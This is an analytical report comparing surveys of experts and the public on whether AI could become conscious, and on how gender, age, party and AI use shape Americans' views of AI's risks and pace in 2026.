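The newest specialist forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of 67 people by Lucius Caviola and Brad Saad. They included specialists in digital minds, AI research and policy, forecasting, philosophy and cognitive science. The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

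These figures look more striking because the panel counted only minds with a roughly human capacity for welfare. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, an interview with Caviola, the interviewer called the 90% even more staggering for that reason, since he expected machines to reach some basic level of sentience first. If he is right, the same people should give an even higher probability to an AI with any experience at all. But simulated brains also count, and some participants may think these are more likely to be conscious than successors to today's chatbots.

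### The results side by side

| Survey | Year of answers | Sample | What the question asked | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francken and colleagues | 2018–2019 | Attendees of a consciousness conference | Could current or future machines have consciousness? | About two-thirds said yes |
| PhilPapers Survey | 2020 | About 1,100 academic philosophers | Are some current or future AI systems conscious? | Current: 3% for, 82% against. Future: 39% for, 27% against |
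| Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | 582 AI researchers | How likely is an AI system with subjective experience by a given year, or never? | Medians: 25% in 2034, 70% in 2100, 10% never |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | 825 US adults | The same | Medians: 30% in 2034, 60% in 2100, 25% never |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | 254 of the AI researchers | Could AI that suffers become a reality, and how likely is it by 2100? | 67% said it could; median 40% by 2100 |
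| *Futures with Digital Minds* | 2025 | 67 invited specialists | Are digital minds possible, and when will the first exist? | Medians: 90% possible, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2100 |

The last column mixes probabilities with shares of people, so the AI researchers' 70% and the philosophers' 39% are not comparable. If every philosopher thought conscious AI was 70% likely, nearly all of them might have leaned towards accepting it, and the survey would have reported close to 100%.

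The question about eight mental capacities allows a fairer comparison, because its results are also percentages of people. For subjective experience, 12% of AI researchers answered "never", while 27% of philosophers rejected consciousness in future AI. Among philosophers who took a side, 59% accepted it, compared with the 88% of AI researchers who chose some date. AI researchers seem more open to the idea, but it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to their field, because they had no way to say they were unsure and they answered four years later, after ChatGPT.

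The surveys also used different terms, which respondents don't always treat as equivalent. Philosophers usually take consciousness to mean subjective experience. But when Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers which capacities consciousness requires, only 53% included subjective experience, while 79% included self-awareness and 52% intelligence. Someone who thinks of consciousness as a kind of self-monitoring could expect machines to have it and still doubt that they will feel anything. So we cannot safely compare the two-thirds of conference attendees who said that machines could be conscious with any figure for AI researchers' views on subjective experience in machines.

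### Why might fields differ?

Theories of consciousness are the most direct explanation. Functionalists think mental states are defined by what they do, so a machine with the right organisation would have them whatever it is made of. In the PhilPapers Survey, 33% of philosophers favoured functionalism, more than any other theory, and 22% favoured dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical. A further view, that conscious states are identical to brain states, had 13% support and is the hardest to reconcile with a conscious computer.

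Many philosophers also doubt that running the right program is enough to produce a mind. In the survey, two-thirds said that no understanding takes place in the Chinese room, John Searle's imaginary case of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language. Similarly, 54% thought that a person whose brain was replaced by a digital copy would die, and 28% thought the person would survive. Neither question is directly about experience, but both results fit with doubt that software can be conscious.

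Several leading scientific theories more readily allow for conscious machines. According to *AI and Consciousness*, the leading one is probably global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Its best-known advocate, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. One of those colleagues, Hakwan Lau, defends a rival, higher-order theory, on which a state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. Attendees at a consciousness conference who hold such theories would probably say that machines could be conscious.

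Computer scientists have a professional reason to lean the same way, since a program does the same thing on any suitable machine. Blum and Blum (2022) proposed a model called the Conscious Turing Machine in *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective*. The model builds on the workspace idea and does not depend on any particular material, but one example is weak evidence of what most AI researchers think. Dreksler and colleagues did not ask their respondents about theories of consciousness, so their data cannot show whether the theories AI researchers hold explain their answers.

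The groups may also disagree about what counts as a sign of experience. The same survey asked whether an AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human at various jobs. For a therapist, 68% of the public and 43% of AI researchers said yes, and for a fair judge, 61% and 33% did. People who think good therapy requires feeling could conclude either that a chatbot that comforts its users feels something or that it isn't really doing therapy. This may be why the public gave higher chances than the researchers did both that AI has subjective experience now and that it never will.

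Selection is another possible explanation, because people choose their fields partly based on what they already believe. Someone convinced that no machine could think has less reason to study AI, and someone who finds the idea of digital minds absurd is unlikely to specialize in them. Selection is the greatest concern for the panel of 67, whose members qualified partly through their work on digital minds. It is also a concern for the newer field that *The state of AI consciousness research* describes, whose researchers assume they can study AI systems without first explaining why any physical process produces experience. Many philosophers who think that problem is fundamental would presumably stay away. No survey here followed people before and after they entered a field, so none can separate selection from what the field taught them.

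Fields also attract different kinds of people. Among the AI researchers, 85% were men, 68% were 35 or younger, and 61% were not at all religious, compared with 33% of the public sample. These traits did not significantly predict when respondents expected AI to have subjective experience. But the regressions covered only the expected dates, not the probability that respondents gave to "never". The groups differed most on that probability, so religion could still explain part of the gap. The regressions also left out region of origin, although 49% of the researchers came from Asia.

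Specialists can mean different things by "possible". According to *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch closed a 2001 symposium by remarking that no known law or principle forbids subjective feelings in artifacts. Dreksler and colleagues place his 2019 work on the sceptical side of the debate. The two positions are compatible, because a conscious machine could be physically possible but nothing like the computers that people build. The 67 members of the digital-minds panel gave 90% for "possible in principle" and 65% for "by 2100". The same people answered both questions, so differences between fields can't explain the 25-point gap.

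A scientist's starting assumption can also affect their answer. *Everything and nothing is conscious* distinguishes the assumption that best fits the evidence from the one that is most useful for research. A neuroscientist might work on the assumption that only creatures with nervous systems and complex cognition are conscious, and demand several lines of evidence before counting anything else as conscious, while privately thinking there is a fair chance of machine consciousness. Asking which view they accept may elicit the working assumption, whereas asking for a probability is more likely to elicit the private estimate. This could be another reason philosophers look more sceptical than the people who gave percentages.

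Most AI researchers think the opinions of experts in other fields should also matter in deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience. When Dreksler and colleagues asked them whose opinions should count, 77% rated technical AI experts very or extremely important, 75% gave that rating to neuroscientists and psychologists, and 58% gave it to philosophers of mind.

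## Do women and men differ about AI's risks and pace, and why?

Gender did not significantly predict forecasts of AI with subjective experience, but it predicts how people feel about AI. In the best recent poll, women were more pessimistic than men about AI's effects by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points. There is only weak evidence that women are more likely than men to expect a catastrophe, and almost none that the two differ on how fast AI will advance.

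### The size of the gap in 2026

The best recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults from its random-sample panel in February and published the results in June. It republished them in October as Park's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026).

Pew asked what effect AI would have over the next 20 years. For society, 43% of women and 36% of men expected a negative effect, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected a positive one. For themselves, 33% of women and 27% of men expected a negative effect, while 17% of women and 29% of men expected a positive one. These gaps of 6 to 12 points are almost certainly real, since chance alone could produce a gap of only three or four points in a sample of this size.

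The gap between men and women is larger for optimism about AI than for pessimism, because more women than men say they don't know. When asked how AI will affect them personally, men are 12 percentage points more likely than women to give a positive answer. Women are more likely to expect harm and more likely to be unsure, and each accounts for half of that difference.

A Morgan Stanley survey, which Peck (2026) reported in *Women don't like AI. They have reasons*, seems to show a far larger gap than Pew's. The bank polled 2,000 consumers in late September and subtracted the share with a negative view of AI from the share with a positive one. Men scored +30 and women −1, a gap of 31 points. Part of the difference from Pew arises because a person who moves from a positive to a negative view counts twice in this score. Scored the same way, Pew's answers about society give −14 for men and −32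 for women, a gap of 18 points. The remaining 13 points could come from the sample or from the question, which asked about overall perception of AI rather than its effects over 20 years. Chance could also account for several of them.

Women's score in Morgan Stanley's survey was +6 in April and has since fallen seven points, while men's views have stayed roughly steady. The gap may not have grown, because a seven-point fall is about as much as chance could produce if the April sample was of similar size.

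### Catastrophe and speed

Being concerned about AI's general effects is different from believing it could end in catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reported that 38% of US adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

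The overall figure of 73% doesn't show whether women and men differ, because it would be the same with women at 78% and men at 68% as with both at 73%. Pew's results make it likely that women are more concerned than men, but concern about survival is so common that it must include a large share of men.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compares women and men more directly, covering 1,151 people and nine kinds of anxiety. Women averaged 3.10 for fear of a machine revolt and men 2.95, a very small difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. It was barely statistically significant, and with nine comparisons, at least one will often look significant by chance. Women also scored 0.21 points higher on general suspicion of technology. Men scored slightly higher on fear of losing their jobs to AI and on anxiety about interacting with it, so the direction of the gap depends on the type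 of fear.

Pew found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 14% of women and 23% of men thought the pace was about right. These answers don't show whether women and men have different timelines, because a person can think AI is advancing too quickly whether they expect human-level AI in five years or in fifty. Finding out would require asking for dates or probabilities, as Dreksler and colleagues did for AI with subjective experience. They found no significant gender difference, but that result may not carry over to forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

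| Belief | What the survey asked | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concern | Effect on society will be negative (Pew) | 36% | 43% | 7 points |
| General concern | Effect on me will be negative (Pew) | 27% | 33% | 6 points |
| General concern | Positive minus negative views (Morgan Stanley) | +30 | −1 | 31 points |
| Catastrophe | Fear of a machine revolt, average rating (*The social anatomy of AI anxiety*) | 2.95 | 3.10 | 0.15 on the rating scale |
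| Speed, as a judgment | AI is advancing too quickly (Pew) | 58% | 68% | 10 points |
| Speed, as a forecast | When AI will have subjective experience (Dreksler and colleagues) | – | – | Not significant |

### Do women worry more because they use AI less?

Men have used AI more than women, and people who use it tend to think better of it. If that fully explained the gap in attitudes, the gap should shrink as women's use catches up.

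Women are now almost as likely as men to use chatbots. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women told Pew that they had used a chatbot. In February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women said they used one. The size of the change is approximate, because Pew reworded the question and in 2024 asked it only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. But the 2026 difference in use is too small to explain by itself the 10-point difference in who thinks AI is moving too fast. Even if every user disagreed with every non-user, a 3-point difference in use would produce at most a 3-point difference in opinion.

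Men still use chatbots more often, with 27% using them daily compared with 20% of women. This difference could explain some of the gap in attitudes, but probably not much. If daily users were 30 points less likely than everyone else to think AI is moving too fast, the difference in daily use would account for about 2 points of the 10-point gap. Familiarity might explain more, because 55% of men and 41% of women said they had heard a lot about AI. Men were also more likely to say that chatbots help their productivity (35% compared with 25%), so they may get more of what they want from the same amount of use.

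People may not report their use accurately, either. Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) combined a survey of more than 5,000 US adults with records of what people did on their desktop computers. In the survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI. The browsing records showed no statistically significant difference in whether men and women had ever used it. Among those who had, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI and women 2.9%. The survey and the records could differ because the records leave out phones, or because some women don't mention their use. The women's advocacy group LeanIn told Peck that colleagues often criticise women for using AI at work and praise men for it.

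Worry about AI may reduce its use. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed two waves of a UK government survey from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents. About 21% of men and 16% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment. It exceeded 45 percentage points among young, digitally skilled people with many such worries, though they were a small part of the sample.

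Stephany and Duszynski also modelled men's and women's AI use separately. Worry about AI's risks to society was among the strongest predictors of use for women and mattered less for men. When they matched similar people from the two years, greater optimism about AI went with a larger rise in use among women. The survey questioned different people each year, so it can't show whether people's worries came before their decision to avoid AI. But the results fit the view that many women use AI less because they disapprove of it. If so, adjusting for use would hide part of the gender gap in views about AI.

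### Do women's jobs explain it?

Women hold a large share of the clerical, administrative and customer service jobs that AI is likely to disrupt. Smith (2026) found in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI, largely among workers without a bachelor's degree. According to Peck, women are getting a quarter or less of new high-paying AI jobs.

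Women thus have reasons to expect less from AI, but job exposure doesn't fully explain the gap. Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein, political scientists who study attitudes to automation, told Fortune (2026) that women saw AI as riskier than men did, whether AI threatened their jobs or was likely to help them at work. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, men were slightly more afraid than women of losing their jobs to AI.

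Support at work is a more promising explanation than the kind of job. In the Shorenstein survey, employed women were less likely than men to report training in AI, mentoring, or encouragement to use it. Men and women who had this support used AI more and saw more value in it. The survey doesn't show whether the support changed their minds or whether employers gave it to people who were already keen on AI.

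### Risk aversion and the job-gain experiment

Women may also dislike gambles of any kind more than men do, and AI is a gamble. Magistro, Borwein, Michael Alvarez, Bart Bonikowski and Peter Loewen tested this idea by surveying 3,049 people in the United States and Canada. The respondents came from an opt-in panel in November 2023, according to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, so the sample has the weaknesses of opt-in polls.

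Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, as The Brighter Side of News reported in *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. The gap is about half a point, and both averages are just below the midpoint. Women's average was 11% higher, which Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) misreports as women being about 11% more likely to think the risks larger. Magistro says the gap is about as large as the well-known gender gap in attitudes to international trade.

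The researchers measured attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so anyone who prefers the certain money is avoiding risk. More women than men chose the certain money. Among people who made that choice, women saw clearly more risk in AI than men did, while women and men who chose the gamble saw similar risk.

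The researchers also used education as a rough measure of exposure to AI, assuming that people with degrees can adapt more easily. Respondents without a degree saw more risk, but women saw more risk than men with or without one, so exposure measured this way also leaves much of the gap unexplained.

The team then ran a preregistered experiment in which each respondent read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the chance that adopting it would lead to a net gain in jobs, from 100% down to 30%, and asked respondents to rate their support for the plan on a five-point scale. Women and men supported the plan about equally when a gain was certain, but women's support fell faster as the odds got worse. At a 30% chance, women's average support was 2.63 and men's was 2.98.

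Magistro concluded that the gap comes from "aversion to uncertainty". The experiment is good evidence that the odds of job gains affect women's support more than men's, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is the reason. Lowering the chance of job gains from 100% to 30% makes the outcome worse as well as less certain. Women may dislike the uncertainty, or they may mind lost jobs more than men do, or they may expect the losses to fall on jobs like theirs, in which case the result would reflect exposure to job loss. An experiment that varied the certainty but kept the expected number of jobs the same could test whether uncertainty is the reason.

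The lottery question has a similar limit. The researchers could vary the odds in the story, but they couldn't assign people to be cautious. Cautious women may differ from cautious men in other ways, such as income or savings, and $1,000 for certain is worth more to someone who is short of money.

Women's written answers suggest that doubt about AI's benefits partly explains the difference. Women were 6 to 7 points more likely than men to say they did not know what the benefits were, and 2 to 3 points more likely to say they were not sure or that there were none. This fits Pew's finding that women answered "not sure" more often.

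### Trust and values

Women trust AI less than men do, according to the Shorenstein Center, and more often associate it with concern, worry and anxiety. Men more often associate it with curiosity, optimism and excitement. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults, men and women combined, had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Low trust in AI is a poor explanation of the gender gap because distrust may itself come from worry about AI. Women also have some specific reasons for distrust. Both women and men in the Shorenstein survey thought AI development represented men's needs and perspectives better than women's. In the center's review of news coverage, headlines about AI named men 14.6 times as often as women.

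Differences in values could matter too. Stephany and Duszynski cite research in which women on average report more social compassion and more support for equality than men do. People with those values might object to AI's effects on others even if they expected to benefit themselves. Women in the UK survey who worried about society's mental health or the environment used AI less, which roughly fits this explanation.

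The Morgan Stanley poll gives this idea less support. Among people with negative views of AI, about equal shares of men and women mentioned scams and misinformation. Women were only slightly more likely to say AI was developing too quickly without enough safeguards (57% against 54%). More women than men objected to a data center near their home (44% against 36%), and more men worried about data privacy (49% against 39%). Men and women who dislike AI thus give broadly similar reasons, and the main difference is how many of each dislike it.

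### The white male effect

Gender gaps in worry also appear for hazards other than AI. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, interviewed a random sample of 1,512 people in the United States by telephone. The respondents rated the health risk from 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, suntanning and alcohol, on a scale from 1 to 4. White women gave higher ratings than white men for every hazard. Among the 214 respondents who were not white, men and women differed significantly only on stress. Nonwhite men often gave higher ratings than white women.

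These results count against several explanations of the gender gap. If women worried more because of their biology or because society raises them to care for others, nonwhite women should also worry more than nonwhite men. Lack of scientific knowledge doesn't explain the gap well either. Flynn and colleagues cite a study in which female physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technology than their male colleagues did. Income, education and politics explained little of the gap in Flynn and colleagues' own data. The nonwhite sample was small, though, so the study could have missed a modest gender gap there.

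Researchers call this pattern the white male effect. To find out which white men accounted for it, Flynn and colleagues removed those with the lowest risk ratings, one at a time, until the average for the remaining white men matched everyone else's. They removed 246 of the 616 white men. These 246 were better educated, richer and more conservative than the other respondents. They were also more likely to trust government and industry to manage technological risks (48% against 31%) and to trust the experts who run nuclear power plants (63% against 40%).

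The method reveals less than it seems to, because removing enough low scorers from the lower-scoring group will always close a gap between two averages. It was therefore bound to find a group of unworried white men. The comparison group also contained 124 women and nonwhite men whose ratings were as low as those of the 246. If those 124 people were just as trusting, trust would go with low worry in general and would have little to do with being a white man.

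In *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), Finucane and colleagues reported a later national survey in which white men again stood apart, but concluded that the differences were more complex than researchers had first thought. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* describes a survey in "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana. Women there also saw more risk than men, and Black residents more than white ones, mostly because some white men saw very little.

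Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, proposed that people judge dangers in ways that protect the standing of their groups. Someone whose status comes from running a factory, for example, has a motive to doubt that factories are dangerous. Kahan and colleagues called this identity-protective cognition in a 2007 paper, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*. Under this theory, being male affects how people judge a risk only where men's standing depends on the activity under attack. For abortion, which challenges the status that traditional communities give to motherhood, the theory predicts that women with traditional views will be the most alarmed.

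To test the idea, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, surveyed 1,844 US adults by telephone. They scored each person on two scales, one for support for social hierarchy against equality and the other for individualism against concern for the community. Respondents then rated the risks of nuclear power, global warming and pollution, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

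| White respondents' outlook | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and individualist | 2.61 | 2.90 | 0.29 |
| Hierarchical and community-minded | 2.80 | 3.07 | 0.27 |
| Egalitarian and individualist | 3.10 | 3.28 | 0.18 |
| Egalitarian and community-minded | 3.23 | 3.35 | 0.12 (not significant) |

Outlook mattered more than gender. Hierarchical, individualist white men rated the risks 0.62 points lower than egalitarian, community-minded white men, twice the largest gender gap in the table. When the researchers added hierarchical white men to their regression as a separate group, gender no longer had a significant effect. But among egalitarian individualists, white women still saw significantly more risk than white men, so the gap does not come only from men who favour hierarchy.

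The same survey recorded how much people enjoyed taking risks, which had almost no link with how they rated environmental dangers once the researchers accounted for other traits. Magistro and colleagues found that attitudes to risk played a much stronger role in views about AI. The two studies measured these attitudes differently, and losing a job to AI is a more personal risk than global warming. Still, the contrast is a reason to be cautious about explaining the gender gap on AI by risk aversion alone.

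### Does AI fit the pattern?

Women see more risk than men in AI, as they do in almost every other hazard researchers have asked about. This suggests that much of the gap may have little to do with AI itself. Explanations specific to AI, such as differences in chatbot use, are needed only if the gap is wider for AI than for other hazards, and then only for the difference.

Kahan's account predicts, more specifically, that people who value hierarchy and free enterprise will be the most inclined to dismiss AI's dangers, because men lead most AI companies and hold most technical jobs in the field. Conservatives are a rough stand-in for that group, but in an early study, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they saw more risk than liberals did in driverless cars and in AI that makes medical diagnoses. Men still saw less risk than women, so the gender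 gap appeared without the political pattern that Kahan's account predicts.

By 2026 the politics had changed, at least in some polls. Morgan Stanley's score was +31 for conservatives and 0 for liberals, and Democrats were already somewhat more worried than Republicans in the Pew poll that Roser cites. One possible reason is that people in 2021 were judging unfamiliar machines that might take over a doctor's or driver's decisions, while people in 2026 were also judging a large industry and its data centers. Conservatives may be warier of the machines and more comfortable with the industry. But Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reported that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern.

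Comparing the gender gap across racial groups would be a better test. If views on AI follow the pattern Flynn and colleagues found, the gap should be wide among white Americans and small or absent among others. Pew's chapter compares all men with all women, so it can't show whether this is true.

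## Do younger and older people expect different AI futures?

Age was the clearest demographic predictor of believing that AI is already sentient, but it is a weaker and less stable predictor of how people expect AI to turn out. Until 2024, the common assumption that young adults are more positive about AI because they use it more was roughly true of Americans. In most polls from 2026, however, adults under 30 expect at least as much harm from AI as older adults do.

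### Age gaps in the 2026 polls

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports what each age group expected over the next 20 years, based on the same February survey as Pew's figures on gender.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
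| Expect a positive effect on society | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Not sure about the effect on society | 8% | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| Expect a negative effect on themselves | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |

Optimism about AI's effect on society was about equally rare at every age. Adults under 30 were 13 percentage points more likely than those over 65 to expect a negative effect, and 13 points less likely to be unsure. Some of the age gap may therefore exist because more older people were undecided. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap in negative answers was about 8 points.

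Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different question. It reported that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults.

YouGov (2026) found the opposite in May. Adults under 30 were the age group most likely to be optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, at 33%. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so the random-sample polls deserve more weight, especially on young adults. Even in YouGov's poll, pessimists clearly outnumbered optimists in every age group.

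Polls give conflicting results on whether age affects views on the pace of AI. In Pew's February survey, between 61% and 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. In YouGov's May poll, 64% of adults under 30 and 79% of those over 65 thought so. In late September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled a random sample of 2,140 adults, and 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People under 30 in that poll were more concerned than people aged 60 or older (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Age is probably not a strong influence, since one poll found almost no gap and the other two found gaps in opposite directions.

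None of those questions was about when AI would reach a given level of ability. The March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll came a little closer. It asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and 54% of both Gen Z adults (born from 1997 to 2008) and Baby Boomers (born from 1946 to 1964) said it was. The generations in between were within 5 points of that figure. This fits Dreksler and colleagues' finding that age did not significantly predict forecasts of AI with subjective experience.

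The clearest age comparison on extinction dates from 2023, when YouGov found adults under 30 twice as likely as those over 65 to be at least somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity. Concern has since spread. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction from AI likely. In September, Quinnipiac found 73% of adults concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. At that level, young adults could still be twice as likely as over-65s to be concerned only if no more than half of over-65s were concerned. The gap has probably narrowed, though YouGov and Quinnipiac used different wording and kinds of sample.

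### Do heavier users feel better about AI?

They do in some respects. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys of a random-sample panel, with about 1,300 US adults in each. The centre sorted people by how often they had used AI in the past month, and heavy users were those who had used it many times or almost every day. The table shows the share who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

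| Effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 54% | 40% | 29% | 47% | 30% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% | 51% | 29% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% | 69% | 50% |
| Mental health (February–March) | 47% | 50% | 45% | 53% | 41% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% | 72% | 64% |

Heavier users were more optimistic about the country and about education, but just as worried about jobs and privacy as lighter users. As with gender, it is unclear whether the use or the opinion comes first.

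Young adults are an exception to the general pattern that people who use AI more expect better effects from it. They use AI more than older people but expect worse effects. Among adults under 30, 37% were heavy users, 48% light users and 15% non-users. If heavy, light and non-users in each age group had answered as they did in the whole sample, 38% of adults under 30 and 42% of over-65s would have expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. The actual figures were 47% and 30%. The survey included only 213 adults under 30 and 289 over 65, so the 17-point gap could be off by about ten points, but the spring survey found a 21-point gap.

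Worry about jobs is an obvious explanation, but polls disagree about how far young adults stand out. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Gen Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, against 66% of Baby Boomers. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that adults under 30 (73%) were as likely to expect job losses as those aged 30 to 64, and more likely only than the over-65s (63%). In Gallup's survey, young adults were less likely to expect losses than people aged 45 to 59 (75% against 84%), and CBS News (2026) also found younger people somewhat less likely to expect them. It is fairly safe to say that young adults worry more about jobs than retired people do, but not that they worry more than the middle-aged.

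In Annenberg's spring survey, young workers were less worried about their own jobs than workers aged 30 to 49. Among all adults, 29% of those under 30 and 44% of those aged 30 to 49 worried about losing their job or some of their hours. Among those who were working, the figures were about 33% and 48%. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on, but that question also covers a parent's or partner's job.

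Young adults also have more doubts than older adults about what AI does to thinking. In Pew's February survey, about 38% of chatbot users under 30 said chatbots help their own creativity and 30% said they hurt it. Among users over 65, about 43% said they help and 9% said they hurt. In April, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 58% of people aged 18 to 34 thought college students were more likely to use AI to avoid learning than to learn, compared with 47% of all adults. Many of the younger respondents have probably seen classmates do this.

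The evidence on relationships is more mixed. One in five adults under 30 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those over 65. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that younger and older people had similar views on whether chatbots helped or hurt their own relationships. Pew's earlier work found that young adults largely expect AI to make human connection harder to find. Young adults may worry more about other people's relationships than their own.

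### Age, generation and the moment

When a poll finds that older people are more worried about AI, there are at least two possible reasons. People may become warier as they age, or people born in earlier decades may always have been warier. A single poll cannot separate the two, because everyone who was over 65 in 2021 was also born before 1957. The timing of a poll also affects everyone's answers, but this effect can't be detected until the poll is repeated.

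Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Comparing the first and latest polls tells us more than either poll alone, but it still leaves some questions open.

| Age when asked | More concerned, 2021 | More concerned, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 55% | +24 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 51% | +17 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 47% | +6 |
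| 65+ | 43% | 59% | +16 |

Concern rose in every age group after 2021, so when people were asked must have mattered a great deal. If only age mattered, 31% of the new under-30s would have been more concerned, the same share as in 2021. If only generation mattered, people would have kept their 2021 views, and the over-65s, who are mostly the same people in both polls, would have stayed at about 43%. For people over 30, most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out.

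People aged 18 to 29 in 2021 were 23 to 34 in 2026, which put them in the two youngest groups, where 55% and 51% were more concerned. Probably about 53% of them were therefore more concerned, a rise of some 22 points in five years. Getting older is an unlikely cause, since people aged 30 to 49 were only 3 points more concerned than the under-30s in 2021.

That last step relies on an assumption that no number of polls can check, because a person's age is always the year of the poll minus their year of birth. Suppose concern rises by a quarter of a point with each year of age, which would roughly produce the 12-point gap of 2021. Polls would give the same results if age had no effect, concern rose by a quarter of a point every calendar year, and people born in each year were a quarter of a point less concerned than those born the year before. Researchers have to choose between these explanations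 on other grounds, for example by judging that five years of ageing is unlikely to change someone's opinion of AI much.

The table also doesn't show why concern rose most among the young. They may be worried because they are starting their careers, in which case the worry should fade as they settle and reappear in the next group of young adults. Or they may have become wary because they met chatbots at school, and will still be wary at 50. The polls are too recent to distinguish between these explanations. Research!America (2026) found that 60% of people aged 18 to 24 but only 37% of those aged 25 to 34 agreed more with a statement about AI's risks than with one about its benefits. That would fit the school explanation, but a 23-point gap between neighbouring age groups could also be largely due to small samples.

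The age gap in attitudes to AI has changed quickly, so a single year's survey can mislead. In Pew's 2024 poll, over-65s were 20 points more likely than under-30s to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2026 the difference was 4 points. In Gallup's surveys the gap reversed. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of under-30s who said AI does more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%, while the share of all adults went from 40% to 39%. Since under-30s are about a fifth of adults, the share among people 30 and over must have fallen from about 42% to 37%.

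Surveying the same people again shows the effect of current events more clearly, because their birth years stay the same. Annenberg reached 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. Their opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points, a change too fast for ageing or generation to explain. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Measuring the effect of ageing would require following the same people for many years, and Our World in Data notes that even ordinary polls rarely ask comparable questions over a long period.

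### Party and education

Party is often a stronger predictor than age. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the AP-NORC poll a week later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

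Quinnipiac's March poll allows a fairer comparison, because the same 1,397 people answered every question.

| Groups compared | Very concerned about AI | Very or somewhat excited | AI is moving faster than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats / Republicans | 49% / 28% | 31% / 38% | 58% / 51% |
| Women / men | 44% / 32% | 31% / 40% | 56% / 45% |
| Degree / no degree | 39% / 38% | 43% / 31% | 53% / 50% |
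| Gen Z / Baby Boomers | 35% / 39% | 35% / 34% | 54% / 54% |

Generation made almost no difference to any of the three answers. The exception was people born before 1946, of whom only 20% were excited about AI and half said they knew hardly anything about it. Party made a larger difference, with a 21-point gap in the share of people who were strongly concerned.

Age mattered more than party when people predicted AI's effects. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative effect on the country, while the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 17 points. The party and age gaps were similar on jobs, at 16 and 19 points. Party mattered much more on regulation, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, while the youngest and oldest adults differed by 4 points.

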